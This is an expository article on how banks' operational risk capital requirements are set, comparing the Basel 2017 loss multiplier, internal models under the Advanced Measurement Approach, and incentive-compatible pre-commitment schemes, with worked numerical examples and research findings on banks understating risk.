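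As a result, a bank can lower its requirement much faster by selling a bad business than by repairing it. Suppose one business causes half of the example bank's losses. If the bank sells it and the supervisor agrees to exclude its losses, the requirement falls by €250m at once, on top of any reduction for the lost income. If the bank instead repairs the business and the losses stop, the same €250m reduction takes ten years.

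A buyer under the same rules must add the acquired business's last ten years of losses to its own record, so it will pay less for a business with a bad record. The seller therefore still bears some of the cost, unless it finds a buyer outside bank regulation.

Supervisors have good reasons to be strict about exclusions. Migueis notes that card fraud losses soon stop after a bank closes its credit card business, but that lawsuits over a business can continue after the bank has left it. The Basel Committee also had no data on exclusions when it estimated the effects of the new standard. If supervisors grant exclusions freely, capital could fall by an amount that nobody has estimated.

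A legal loss enters the record when the bank sets aside a reserve for it. If the bank postpones a €1bn reserve by one year, it also postpones the cost of holding extra capital, which is €36m a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, the delay is worth about €20m. This is small compared with the risk that a longer fight ends in a larger fine, but it gives the bank a reason to settle late.

According to GlobalCapital, a bank's requirement under the old rules could also rise when its competitors paid large fines, so other banks' settlements could still raise the requirement of a bank that had settled early and cooperated. The 2017 multiplier removes this problem by using only the bank's own losses.

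Banks still have some choice over when they record losses. If a large loss has not yet reached a bank's profit and loss account, the bank must add it to its loss record within a period "commensurate with the size and age of the pending item". Peters and colleagues criticised this wording in the 2016 proposal as too vague to prevent manipulation, but the Committee kept it. Peters and colleagues also objected that money set aside for expected losses counted in both the business indicator and the loss record, which discourages banks from setting it aside. This double counting can still happen under the 2017 standard, at least when a bank's other operating expense exceeds its other operating income.

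### Hidden losses

Hiding a loss lowers a bank's requirement as much as preventing it would, and may be cheaper. Peters and colleagues called the 2016 proposal "the most formidable disincentive to report losses". They warned that banks could ignore losses, split them up or record them under another type of risk.

The 2017 standard makes it less useful for a bank to split a large loss into smaller ones. Under the 2016 proposal, each euro of a €12m loss counted 14 times, but if the bank recorded two losses of €6m, each euro counted only 7 times. Now each euro counts 15 times whether or not the loss is split, unless the pieces are smaller than €20,000, the minimum for including a loss. National supervisors can raise this minimum to €100,000 for larger banks. Banks must also treat losses with a common cause as a single loss.

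Banks can still lower their recorded losses in other ways. The cost of restoring a damaged system to its previous state counts as a loss, but the cost of improving it does not. This gives banks a reason for relabelling, which means reporting an expense under a heading that receives better treatment. If the example bank passes off a €10m repair as an upgrade, it holds about €4.4m less capital for ten years. A bank can also outsource a risky process, and if the contractor bears the cost of a failure, the bank has no loss to record.

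Banks must have their loss data independently reviewed, and supervisors check its quality. A bank whose data falls short of the standard must hold capital equal to at least the full basic charge. This penalizes a bank with few losses, which would otherwise hold less. But a bank with a bad loss record would otherwise have a multiplier above 1, so holding only the full basic charge would lower its requirement. Supervisors can prevent this by imposing a higher multiplier, but the standard does not require them to.

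### How well past losses predict future ones

The best argument for the multiplier is that banks with high losses tend to keep having them. In *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, Curti and Migueis studied 300,549 losses, totaling more than $230bn, at 38 large US bank holding companies between 2000 and 2017. After controlling for size, income mix, profitability, capital and several other factors, they found that banks with 1% higher average losses over the past year had 0.51% higher losses in the next quarter.

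The number of past losses was more informative about future losses than their average size. A 1% rise in the number was associated with 0.85% higher losses in the next quarter, compared with 0.39% for a 1% rise in the average size. Size, income and the other factors explained 68% of the variation in losses, and adding the number and average size of past losses raised this to 78%.

Curti and Migueis think a bank's past losses help predict its future ones because both reflect the quality of its controls and its attitude to risk, which are hard to measure and change slowly. If so, past losses should be less useful for predicting losses that controls can't prevent. They were least useful for predicting damage to physical assets, which often depends on the weather. Past losses also predicted future ones better than two more direct measures of risk management, one of which was the number of problems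 Federal Reserve examiners found.

Frequent losses can also predict very bad years. Curti and Migueis (2016), in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses*, examined 31 US bank holding companies and estimated how much a bank would lose in a year so bad that only one in twenty was worse. This estimate rose by about $4.6m for each additional loss above $100,000 that a bank suffered in an average year.

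These findings support the use of past losses but not every detail of the 2017 formula. Total losses improved predictions only up to about three years back, but the formula weights all ten years equally and does not include the number of losses as a separate factor. A three-year window would give the example bank its full €250m relief after three years instead of ten, but a single €1bn loss would raise its requirement by 61% instead of 24%. Migueis opposes very short windows because of this instability.

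Banks tended to have lower losses from system failures after more severe ones, which supports the two-bank argument. They may have invested in preventing another failure, in which case the multiplier raises a bank's requirement just as its risk is falling.

Because past losses predict future ones, a multiplier would require more capital where losses are more likely, but it wouldn't necessarily make banks take more care. Workers' compensation provides some evidence on whether experience rating changes behaviour.

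### Experience rating in workers' compensation

Employers buy workers' compensation insurance to cover injuries at work. Injured Workers Online's *Claims suppression & other harms* explains that an Ontario employer's premium starts from the average cost of claims in its class of industry. Experience rating then raises or lowers the premium based on the employer's own claims. An employer can therefore save money by preventing injuries, but also by discouraging claims or getting injured workers back to work sooner.

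Suppose a claim would add $20,000 to an employer's later premiums. The employer would pay up to that amount to prevent the injury, but it would rather pay the injured worker $2,000 not to claim, if the worker would accept.

A systematic review found moderate evidence that a higher degree of experience rating reduces injuries. The evidence for direct enforcement was stronger, but only where inspectors had issued citations and penalties. The possibility of an inspection or a fine seemed to have less effect. Few studies examined experience rating, and most either used crude measures of it or relied on policy changes.

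Ontario substantially increased the degree of experience rating for all firms in 2004. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, examined seven measures of health and safety using data on 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. The evidence is mixed. Some types of claim moved with experience rating in some periods while others did not, and the changes followed longer-term trends. Firms may have concentrated on managing claims and their costs. Because the reform applied to every firm at once, its effects are also hard to separate from other changes at the time.

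Claims data alone can't show whether employers prevented injuries or discouraged workers from reporting them, since both reduce the number of claims. *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems* (Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues, 2012) examines how experience rating affects safety and the behaviour of employers and workers. The literature reviewed describes unintended behaviour, but it is unclear how much of this would disappear without experience rating. In a presentation of the review, Mansfield (2012) listed that as a question for future research, along with experience rating's role in the growth of temporary employment and subcontracting.

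Injured Workers Online, which campaigns against experience rating, is much more certain. It says in *Experience rating* that employers suppress claims and pass their more dangerous jobs to temporary employment agencies, and that there is "little to no evidence" of safer workplaces. The systematic review doesn't support that last point, but the incentives the group describes are real.

A bank would find it harder to hide its losses than an employer would to suppress claims, because the losses pass through audited accounts. Harm to customers is a closer parallel to suppressed claims, because it may not appear in the bank's losses if customers never complain or fail to get their money back. A bank can also keep failures off its record by outsourcing a risky process, much as an employer can by using agency workers.

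### Harms that have left no record

A new bank has no loss history on which to base its requirement. Under the 2017 standard, a bank with less than five years of good loss data normally holds only the basic charge, however good its controls are.

An old bank can face the same problem when a risk is new. According to the Risk.net article *Apac banks fear cyber risk capital shortfall under SMA*, risk managers at Asia-Pacific banks worried that a charge based on past losses would leave them with too little capital if losses from cyberattacks rose. Some thought the charge could also discourage banks from estimating how much they might lose.

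A bank's loss record usually contains no rare disasters, but the multiplier can still give the bank some reason to prevent one if it considers how its capital requirement would rise afterwards. Suppose a control that costs €30m a year removes a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the bank €2.4bn. If the bank survived the disaster, its requirement would rise by about €710m, which would cost it €71m a year for ten years. Avoiding a 1% chance of this is worth about €4.4m a year to the bank. The bank also expects to save €24m a year in losses, so the total benefit is about €28.4m a year, which is less than the control costs.

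Even this incentive depends on the bank surviving. If the owners have only €2.4bn in the bank, as in the first section's example, the disaster wipes out their stake and they never pay the higher charge.

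## Requirements set by the firm's own risk model

A bank usually knows more about its own controls than its supervisor does. Basel II therefore let a bank calculate its capital requirement for operational risk with its own model of the losses it might suffer over the next year. Under this option, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), a new control could lower the requirement as soon as the bank added the control to the model.

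The bank had to hold enough capital to cover its losses in all but the worst year in a thousand (the 99.9th percentile of yearly losses). The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) required a supervisor to monitor the model for a time before approving it, and required the bank to have an independent operational risk department and regular audits. The Committee left the choice of statistical method to the bank.

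### What went into the model

Every model had to use four kinds of information, including the bank's own losses. The bank needed at least five years of loss data, or three when it first adopted the AMA.

Most banks have suffered few severe losses, so they also had to use data on losses at other banks. Migueis describes problems with these data. Commercial databases rely on news reports and company accounts, so they mostly cover the largest losses. Associations such as ORX collect more data, but they usually remove the names of the banks. A smaller bank then can't easily justify scaling down or leaving out a loss at a much larger competitor.

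The third source was scenario analysis. Managers and risk specialists met in workshops, listed what could go wrong, and estimated how often each event might happen and how much it would cost.

Finally, the bank had to consider its business environment and internal controls. Some banks asked their departments to assess their own controls, while others tracked measurable indicators of risk. The Basel Committee wanted these factors to reflect improvements and deterioration "in a more immediate fashion" than loss data could. The bank had to show that each factor affected risk, submit its adjustments to independent review and compare the results with actual losses over time.

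### From losses to capital

Most banks that modelled their losses used the loss distribution approach, which Peters and colleagues set out formally. A bank sorts its losses into as many as 56 cells, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven types of event. For each cell it estimates how many losses occur in a year (N) and how large they are (X). The cell's total loss for the year is

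Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

A computer randomly draws how many losses occur in a year, draws a size for each and adds them up. It simulates a million years this way, and the capital for the cell is the total that only 1,000 of them exceed. The bank then adds up the capital for all its cells, unless it can convince its supervisor that large losses in different cells rarely coincide. The bank can also subtract expected losses that it already covers in other ways.

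For one cell, a formula that Mignola and colleagues use gives roughly the same answer without a simulation:

K ≈ F⁻¹(1 − 0.001/λ) + λ·m

Here λ is the average number of losses a year and m is their average size. The first term is the size of a single loss so large that the bank should expect one like it only once in a thousand years. The second term is the total loss in an average year.

Suppose fraud causes about half of the example bank's €98m of yearly losses. The bank suffers 100 frauds a year, with a median loss of €65,000 and an average of €480,000. The losses follow a lognormal distribution with a spread, σ, of 2, so a few enormous losses raise the average far above the median. The formula gives a capital requirement of about €377m for fraud.

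The fraud control from the earlier examples halves the number of frauds, so λ falls to 50 and the requirement falls by €113m to €264m. Under the AMA, the bank could have this reduction as soon as its supervisor accepted the new estimate, instead of waiting ten years as it would under the 2017 multiplier. The control would then save the bank €35.3m a year from the start (€24m in losses and €11.3m in capital costs), which is more than its €30m cost.

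### Credit for insurance

Buying insurance could also lower a bank's AMA requirement by up to 20%. For a requirement of €1.47bn, that was at most €294m, worth €29.4m a year if capital costs 10%.

The conditions were meant to ensure that the insurer would pay when the bank needed the money. The insurer had to be independent of the bank and have a credit rating of at least A. The policy had to run for at least a year, and the insurer had to give 90 days' notice before cancelling it. As the policy neared its end, the bank had to reduce the credit it took for the policy, and it could take none in the last 90 days. The policy also had to remain valid if supervisors intervened or the bank failed, although it could exclude fines.

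This credit rewarded banks for passing losses to an insurer, which prevents harm only if the insurer charges careful banks less. Banks also found the credit hard to use. The Financial Stability Board (2010) reported that it had raised "some challenges and technical questions", and supervisors issued further guidance.

US rules required a bank to account for any mismatch between what its insurance covered and the losses in its model. Migueis notes that this is difficult with the loss distribution approach, which simulates the size of losses but not the details that determine whether a policy pays. Insurance also often excludes a bank's largest legal risks. Some US banks included insurance through their scenarios, but US banks overall made little use of it. Banks could also ask for credit for other ways of reducing risk, but none had by 2018.

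### A loss too rare to estimate

Five years of data have about a 0.5% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand year, and twenty years have only about a 2% chance. The bank therefore has to estimate its worst losses from the pattern of its smaller ones. In ten years the example bank records 1,000 frauds, but the formula uses the size of loss that only one fraud in 100,000 exceeds.

Small errors in estimating the loss distribution have large effects on the requirement. If the true value of σ is 2, a bank that estimates it from 1,000 losses will usually get a figure between 1.91 and 2.09. The lower figure gives a requirement of about €265m and the higher one about €540m. Two banks with identical risks could therefore have very different requirements, and a supervisor could mistake the lower one for a sign of better controls. The calculation also assumes that losses follow a lognormal distribution.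 Another distribution might fit the 1,000 losses about as well and give a very different figure for the worst year.

According to Mignola and colleagues, the choice of the 99.9th percentile "essentially guaranteed" that models would be neither stable nor comparable. Banks kept adding conditions and selection rules in search of usable results, which made the models more complicated. *Don't let the SMA kill op risk modelling*, an opinion article on Risk.net, also argues that such an extreme figure is of little use to managers, who can do more about the losses they expect in a bad economy, which banks estimate for US stress tests.

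Banks' requirements were even harder to compare across countries. Supervisors in several countries accepted scenarios as the main basis for a bank's estimate, while those in the United States preferred past losses, so a bank's requirement could depend on which country's supervisor had approved its model.

### The incentive to estimate low

Under the AMA, a bank estimated its own risk and gained from a low estimate. Suppose the example bank doesn't buy the fraud control but persuades its supervisor that frauds will fall by half anyway. It gets the same €113m reduction and saves €11.3m a year in capital costs. A bank that buys the control gains only €5.3m a year after paying for it.

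Banks also have a legal reason to estimate low. Migueis points out that they worry an honest estimate of what a lawsuit might cost could increase their liabilities if it became public.

The best evidence that banks act on such incentives comes from other types of risk, where researchers can check estimates against outcomes. From 2007, German banks could use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default to calculate the capital they needed for loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks. The 45 that chose this option accounted for about half of the loans in the sample.

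Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time. During the transition, a bank reported default estimates for all its loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only in portfolios that had already switched to the models. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, when only one bank had something to gain from a low figure. Estimates that counted towards capital were 22–29% lower than those that did not. At the median estimate, this implied a 12.5–17.5% lower capital requirement.

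Across all loans in the portfolios that had switched, the estimates were well below the actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7bn more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans than on loans in the other portfolios, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky.

The recession can't easily explain these results. The pattern appeared in every year until the data ended in 2012, and the comparison within the same firm controls for shocks to the borrower. Banks also underestimated risk most where doing so saved the most capital, such as at banks short of capital.

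Behn and colleagues found that when a bank moved an existing borrower to the new system, its risk estimate for that borrower did not change significantly. The estimates were worst for loans made after the reform. They don't accuse the banks of fraud, but compare this pattern to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted how often trading losses exceeded the banks' own estimates at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, using data from 497 bank-quarters between 2002 and 2013. Each day, a bank estimates a trading loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If its model is accurate, it should exceed its estimate 0.63 times on average in a quarter of about 63 trading days, however risky its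 trading is.

The average rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009, although the overall figure of 0.54 looks accurate. Part of that rise must have come from market turmoil. To separate the effect of incentives, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and removed changes that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it exceeded its estimates 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Strategic reporting would produce this pattern, because banks short of capital gain the most from a low estimate.

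A bank's model might also happen to get worse just as the bank loses capital. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the rule that a bank whose losses exceed its estimate five times in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. After the fifth time, the bank has less to lose from exceeding its estimates again. Banks just over the threshold exceeded their estimates almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just under it. So large a jump at the threshold is hard to explain by banks with five recent failures having worse models than banks with four.

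Two further studies found similar patterns. In *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared banks that lent to the same borrower through a syndicate. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than the others, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods for modelling market risk. A bank can therefore lower its risk estimate through technical choices that are each defensible.

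None of these studies measures gaming of the AMA, and it would be almost impossible to repeat the trading study for operational risk. If a bank's AMA model is accurate, its losses should exceed the estimate once in a thousand years. Even if the estimate is so low that losses have a 1% chance of exceeding it each year, ten years of losses will probably not reveal the error. So banks were much less likely to get caught underestimating operational risk than trading risk, though the incentive to do so was similar.

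### How US supervisors limited the models

US supervisors responded to these problems by restricting what could lower a bank's estimate. In 2011 guidance, they recommended that banks not use scenarios to reduce the estimate from a model of past losses, and that adjustments for controls be small. In 2014 guidance, they added that they would look more closely at any bank that used other banks' losses to lower its estimate. Migueis concludes that a bank's own past losses generally set a floor for its requirement.

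This removed most of the immediate reward for a new control. Suppose the example bank has to estimate the number of frauds from its last ten years of losses. If a new control halves frauds for a year, the ten-year average falls from 100 to 95, and the requirement falls by about €10m instead of €113m. The bank still has to maintain a complicated model, but the requirement responds to a control about as slowly as a requirement based directly on past losses.

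Migueis judged the AMA against the goals in the House bills of 2017 and 2018. He found that the rule was flexible enough to meet all of them, but that US practice did not. To meet the goals, supervisors would have to rely less on losses from businesses that banks had sold, give scenarios and controls more weight, and make it easier for banks to get credit for reducing risk. He expected that meeting the goals in full would lead to gaming, lower capital and requirements that were harder to compare.

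His example of subprime mortgages shows why. A bank that has stopped making subprime loans might ask to remove its losses on them from the model. But if it still makes other mortgages, it is unclear whether it has really left the business. In such cases, the 2014 guidance generally let a bank leave out the closed business's losses when it estimated how often losses occur, but required a much stronger case for ignoring the largest ones when it estimated how bad a loss could be.

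Migueis had similar doubts about evidence on controls. A department's assessment of its own controls is subjective, so it can be as biased as a scenario. Measurable indicators are easier to verify, but for most risks the industry had not agreed on a model for estimating losses from them.

### Repair or abolition

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to abolish the AMA after a review of banks' models. The Committee said the AMA's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices had increased the variation in banks' risk-weighted assets and "eroded confidence" in their capital ratios. The 2017 standard confirmed the decision, and US agencies proposed the same change in 2026.

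Mignola and colleagues agreed that the AMA had serious faults but called it "at least directionally correct". In their two-bank example, the bank that made the repairs could use its own forward-looking estimates to show that its risk had fallen. They proposed a less extreme percentile, industry benchmarks, a narrower range of permitted methods, and models that account for the causes of losses. Peters and colleagues also wanted to keep the AMA and standardise it. They argued that operational risk was a young field in which banks were still converging on good practice, and that a single formula wrongly assumed that losses followed the same pattern at every bank.

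Mignola and colleagues supported their case with simulations in which a simple internal model gave more stable results than the 2016 formula. The comparison favoured the model because they fitted it with the same type of distribution they had used to generate the losses. They also assigned different business indicators to banks with the same pattern of losses, which caused much of the variation in the formula's results.

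A less extreme percentile would make estimation only partly easier. If the example bank had to cover all but the worst year in a hundred, the same error in σ would move its requirement for fraud between roughly €120m and €210m, a ratio of about 1.8, compared with 2 at the 99.9th percentile. Supervisors could check the estimate somewhat sooner, but the eleven US banks together would still expect only about one year that bad in a decade.

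Narrowing the range of methods would make requirements easier to compare. It would also limit banks' use of what they know about their own controls, which was the main reason to let them build models. The American guidance had already narrowed the range somewhat.

Behn and colleagues note that Basel III still lets banks use internal models for the risk of their loans, with tighter limits on how far the models can reduce required capital. There is a case for treating operational risk more strictly. Borrowers default every year, so supervisors can eventually compare a bank's estimates with what happened. They had no comparable way to test the AMA's central estimate.

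Abolishing AMA models could change requirements a great deal. When BNP Paribas stopped using one that had produced more than two-thirds of its operational risk-weighted assets, its operational risk requirement rose by 60%, according to Risk.net's page *SMA*. The size of the increase alone doesn't show whether the model underestimated the bank's risk or the new formula overestimates it.

The evidence from loans and trading gave the Committee good reason to distrust low estimates it couldn't check. But its replacement for the banks' own models also removed the quickest way for a bank with better controls to lower its capital requirement. The repairs Mignola and colleagues proposed would have kept the link between controls and capital requirements, but would not have penalized a bank for a low estimate. Migueis has proposed an alternative that would, by letting banks use their own forecasts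 but requiring more capital from those whose losses turn out higher than forecast.

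## Requirements that reward accurate forecasts

A regulator can take away a bank's gain from underestimating its risk by charging the bank more when its losses exceed its forecast. If the charge is the right size, the rule is incentive-compatible, meaning the bank minimizes its costs by reporting its risk truthfully. The regulator then has less need to check how the bank arrived at its forecast.

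### The simplest rule

At the start of the year, a bank reports an amount q and holds that much capital, which costs it k for each euro. If its losses L exceed q, it also pays a fine of p for each euro of the excess. The rule costs the bank on average

k·q + p·E[max(L − q, 0)]

where E is the average over all the ways the year might turn out. Reporting one euro more costs the bank k. It saves the bank p, but only if losses exceed q, so the average saving is p times the probability of that. The bank does best to raise its report until the cost equals the saving, which happens where

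P(L > q) = k/p

With k = 0.1 and p = 10, the bank reports the 99th percentile of its losses, the amount they have a 1% chance of exceeding.

The bank in the earlier examples loses an average of €98m a year. If its yearly losses follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, reporting too low or too high a figure costs it about 50% more than reporting truthfully.

| Report | Cost of capital | Average fine | Total per year |
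|---|---|---|---|
| €308m (95th percentile) | €31m | €100m | €131m |
| €609m (99th percentile) | €61m | €30m | €91m |
| €1,307m (99.9th percentile) | €131m | €5m | €136m |

A control that lowers the 99th percentile lowers the charge immediately. Suppose the fraud control, which saves the bank €24m of its €98m average losses, reduces losses by the same proportion in every possible year. The bank can then report €149m less, which saves it €15m a year in capital costs, and its average fine falls by €7m. Including the avoided losses, the control is worth €46m a year to the bank, well above its €30m cost.

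That is also more than the €40m of harm the control prevents, so the reward is too large. The ratio of k to p makes the bank's report honest but doesn't ensure that the reward for effort is the right size.

The rule works less well for extreme losses. To make the bank report its 99.9th percentile, the regulator would have to raise the fine to €100 for each euro of excess. If the owners have €2.4bn in the bank, a loss of €1,307m leaves them with €1,093m. Another €11m of losses would bring a fine of €1,100m, which would take everything they have left.

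A firm that faces a ruinous loss may ignore the fine. Suppose a firm has a 1% yearly chance of a €4bn disaster and no other losses, and its owners have €2.4bn at stake. With p = 100, the rule is meant to make the firm report €4bn, which would cost it €400m a year. The firm reports zero instead, because it then pays nothing unless the disaster happens, and the disaster would ruin the owners with or without a fine.

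### Pre-commitment for trading losses

Kupiec and O'Brien, economists at the Federal Reserve, proposed a rule of this kind for banks' trading losses in *A pre-commitment approach to capital requirements for market risk* (1995). The Federal Reserve Board asked for comments on the idea in July 1995, in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk*. American Banker's *Verbatim Fed's Proposal to Let Banks Set Capital Level for Trading* reports that Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, and Alan Blinder, its vice chairman, praised it.

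A bank would choose how much capital to set aside for trading losses over the next three or six months, and commit to keeping its losses below that amount. If it failed, it would face a fine, a higher capital requirement or limits on its trading, and the penalty would grow with the excess. The Federal Reserve Board expected a healthy bank to follow the k/p condition by choosing the amount at which the cost of a little more capital equalled the expected penalty.

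The Board thought this would account for things a statistical model misses, such as how quickly a bank's traders would cut their positions as losses mounted. The bank would also gain from better trading limits or information systems, since it could then safely commit less capital. But the penalty had to be credible. The Board wanted to be able to suspend it after extreme market-wide price movements, though not merely because it would be very costly for one bank. It also recognised that a bank might not care about a penalty it would face only once it was insolvent.

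In *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, Kupiec and O'Brien (1997) modelled a bank whose deposits the government insures at a flat price, which subsidises risky banks. Without any capital rule, the subsidy totalled 69.0 across twelve simulated banks. It fell to 21.2 with a fine of $1 for each dollar of excess loss, to 10.7 with a $2 fine and to 9.9 with a $3 fine.

The higher fines achieved so little because a few banks still preferred to gamble. These banks had made few loans and could put most of their insured deposits into very risky securities. A larger fine did not deter them because the regulator could not collect it if they failed. Kupiec and O'Brien concluded that such banks would need more direct regulation. They also pointed out that a bank could avoid the fine by taking the same risk through loans instead of trading.

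*Bank Capital Standards for Market Risk* (Marshall and Venkataraman, 1997) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that pre-commitment achieved better results than an ordinary capital requirement under most reasonable assumptions. In its model, banks choose either the lowest possible risk or the highest, depending on how much future business they would lose by failing. The best fine was less than 5% of the excess loss for a bank with a valuable business to protect, but could exceed 30% for a bank with little to lose. An ordinary requirement might have to exceed 80% of the second bank's trading assets to have the same effect.

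Fines this low would not make a bank report its 99th percentile under the simple rule. They are enough in this model because they are mainly meant to stop the bank from gambling. Marshall and Venkataraman also assume that the regulator can observe the value of each bank's business and set the fine accordingly.

Other economists were less optimistic. *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital* (1997) treats the plan as a menu of contracts from which each bank picks a combination of capital and possible fines, and finds the proposed fines inefficient and potentially very high. Dowd (2002), in *Assessing the Pre‐Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, concludes that the approach works when banks have unlimited capital and cannot fail, but does not work when banks can fail, which is the situation regulators need it for.

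### The pilot and its critics

Ten large banks, including Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Swiss Bank Corporation, tried the approach for four quarters from October 1996. *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998) presents their report. Before each quarter, the banks told their regulators how much capital they would commit, and afterwards they reported their trading results. They assumed that the only penalty for a breach would be public disclosure.

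No bank exceeded its commitment, and the banks concluded that the approach was a viable alternative to the existing rules, which required them to hold at least three times the loss their own models estimated. The banks generally committed much less than this, which they took as evidence that the existing requirement was too high.

Parkinson (1998), a Federal Reserve official writing in his own name in *Commentary*, was not persuaded. He pointed out that none of the banks had lost money in any of the four quarters, so they would have passed the test with no capital committed. The results included fees and dealing margins as well as gains and losses on the banks' own positions, and one bank earned more than five times its commitment in every quarter. The pilot therefore showed that banks could choose an amount and report it on time, but could not show whether the amount was large enough.

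Parkinson also explained that regulators could not choose one fine for every bank, because the right fine depends on a bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, which regulators cannot observe. Under the simple rule with p = 10, a bank that pays 5% for capital reports its 99.5th percentile loss, while one that pays 15% reports its 98.5th. If both banks had the same losses as the example bank, they would report €781m and €521m. If investors charge weaker banks more for capital, those banks would hold less of it.

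A regulator could offer each bank a menu of capital requirements and penalties, then infer the bank's risk from its choice. But Parkinson thought designing the menu would require the same missing information. Weak banks might also disregard any future penalty. By 1998 the Federal Reserve was still studying pre-commitment, but the Basel Committee was not actively considering it.

As a compromise, Parkinson suggested letting banks hold less capital than the existing rules required, down to some minimum. A bank whose quarterly losses exceeded the amount it had chosen would return to the old rules for an extended period, with a multiplier above three. The threat of having to hold more capital would replace the fine.

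### Migueis's framework for operational risk

Migueis (2017), in *Forward-looking and Incentive-compatible Operational Risk Capital Framework*, also uses future capital requirements as the penalty. Each year, the bank forecasts the 95th percentile of its total operational losses for the coming year, which it should exceed about one year in twenty. It must hold twice that amount. If its losses exceed the forecast, it must hold another $40 of capital in the following year for each dollar of the excess:

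capital = 2 × forecast + 40 × max(last year's losses − last year's forecast, 0)

The number 40 is 2 divided by 5%, the chance that losses exceed a truthful forecast. Migueis derives the formula from a theorem by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery about how to reward a forecaster for stating a percentile truthfully. The reasoning is the same as in the simple rule. If the bank raises its forecast by $1, it holds $2 more this year but avoids holding $40 next year if losses exceed the forecast. The two amounts balance on average when the chance of losses exceeding the forecast is 2/40, or 5%.

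Unlike in the simple rule, the bank's cost of capital cancels out, because both sides of the comparison are amounts of capital. Two banks with the same risk should make the same forecast even if one pays 5% for capital and the other 15%. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know each bank's cost of capital, as long as that cost stays the same from year to year and the bank doesn't discount the future.

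Migueis chose the 95th percentile because estimates of the 99.9th are very uncertain. Doubling the forecast provides a margin of safety, and regulators could choose a different multiple after studying its effects. He advises against a multiple much above five because a forecast may include a large settlement that the bank already expects to pay, and the bank has little reason to hold many times that amount.

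Migueis's example is a bank that loses $800m in an average year. The 95th percentile of its annual losses is $2,513m, and the 99.9th is $10,665m. In most years it holds $5,027m of capital, which is roughly the 99th percentile of its losses. But if losses exceed the forecast by $500m, the bank must hold another $20bn of capital the next year. Migueis therefore considers two ways to soften the penalty and simulates ten million years of each.

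| Version | Average capital | Standard deviation | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole penalty in the next year | $8.3bn | $24.7bn | $103.5bn |
| Penalty spread over ten years | $8.3bn | $7.8bn | $41.3bn |
| Penalty capped, with the rest carried forward | $8.3bn | $5.5bn | $26.2bn |

In the capped version, which he prefers, the penalty can rise each year by at most twice the bank's average losses over ten years, and can never exceed twelve times that average. If the average stays at $800m, the bank in the example spreads its $20bn penalty over five years, holding an extra $1.6bn, $3.2bn, $4.8bn, $6.4bn and $4.0bn in successive years. Smaller penalties are also more believable, because a bank may doubt that a regulator would demand $20bn just after a large loss.

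### How well the penalty keeps forecasts honest

With the capped penalty, the bank's average requirement is lowest, at $8.3bn, when it reports the true 95th percentile. The average rises to $9.0bn if the bank reports its 90th percentile and to $9.2bn if it reports its 98th. A bank that dislikes sudden changes in its requirement might still report the 98th, since this reduces the requirement's standard deviation from $5.5bn to $4.5bn.

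Small misstatements cost the bank little. If the whole penalty falls in the next year, a forecast that is 10% too low reduces this year's requirement by $503m and raises next year's by about $560m on average. A bank that discounts the future at 10% a year would be almost indifferent between that forecast and an accurate one. Migueis acknowledges that discounting would lead banks to forecast too low and that the framework would probably need a further penalty to correct this. Spreading the penalty over ten years makes the problem worse. At the same discount rate, the bank would do best to report roughly its 92nd percentile, or $1.96bn instead of $2.51bn.

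The cap creates a different problem, because a bank that always forecast zero would hold $9.4bn of capital on average, only 13% more than an honest bank. It would almost always be at the cap, so its requirement would be about twelve times its past losses, much like the backward-looking charge that the framework was meant to replace. Its penalty could rise by only about $1.6bn a year, so it would start with very little capital and hold less than an honest bank for the first four years. That might suit managers who didn't expect to stay longer. Migueis warns that much lower caps would stop the penalty from working.

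He would therefore keep the business indicator component as a minimum, which also satisfies the Basel standard. He expects that the minimum would rarely affect US banks' requirements because their losses have been so large. It would set the requirement for the example bank in the earlier sections, because the bank's minimum is €1.47bn and twice its 95th percentile is only €616m. A better control would therefore leave its requirement unchanged. The bank could even raise its forecast to €735m without holding more capital, and the supervisor would then learn little about its risk from the forecast.

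When the minimum doesn't apply, the framework rewards mitigation quickly. If the bank with $800m of average losses buys controls that lower its 95th percentile by 10%, its requirement falls by $503m the next year, which saves it $50m a year if capital costs 10%. The framework treats buying insurance or leaving a risky business the same way. Under the 2017 multiplier, the bank would have to wait for a decade of lower losses.

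The date of a loss also matters a great deal under this framework. Migueis would count a loss when it affects the bank's accounts, including when the bank sets aside money for a lawsuit, and expects the bank to include likely settlements in its forecast. Suppose a bank has already reached its forecast in December and must set aside another $500m for a lawsuit. If it does so at once, its penalty is $20bn. If it can wait until January and include the $500m in its new forecast, it holds at most $1bn more for one year. The 2017 multiplier already gives banks a reason to postpone reserves, but the gain here could be much greater.

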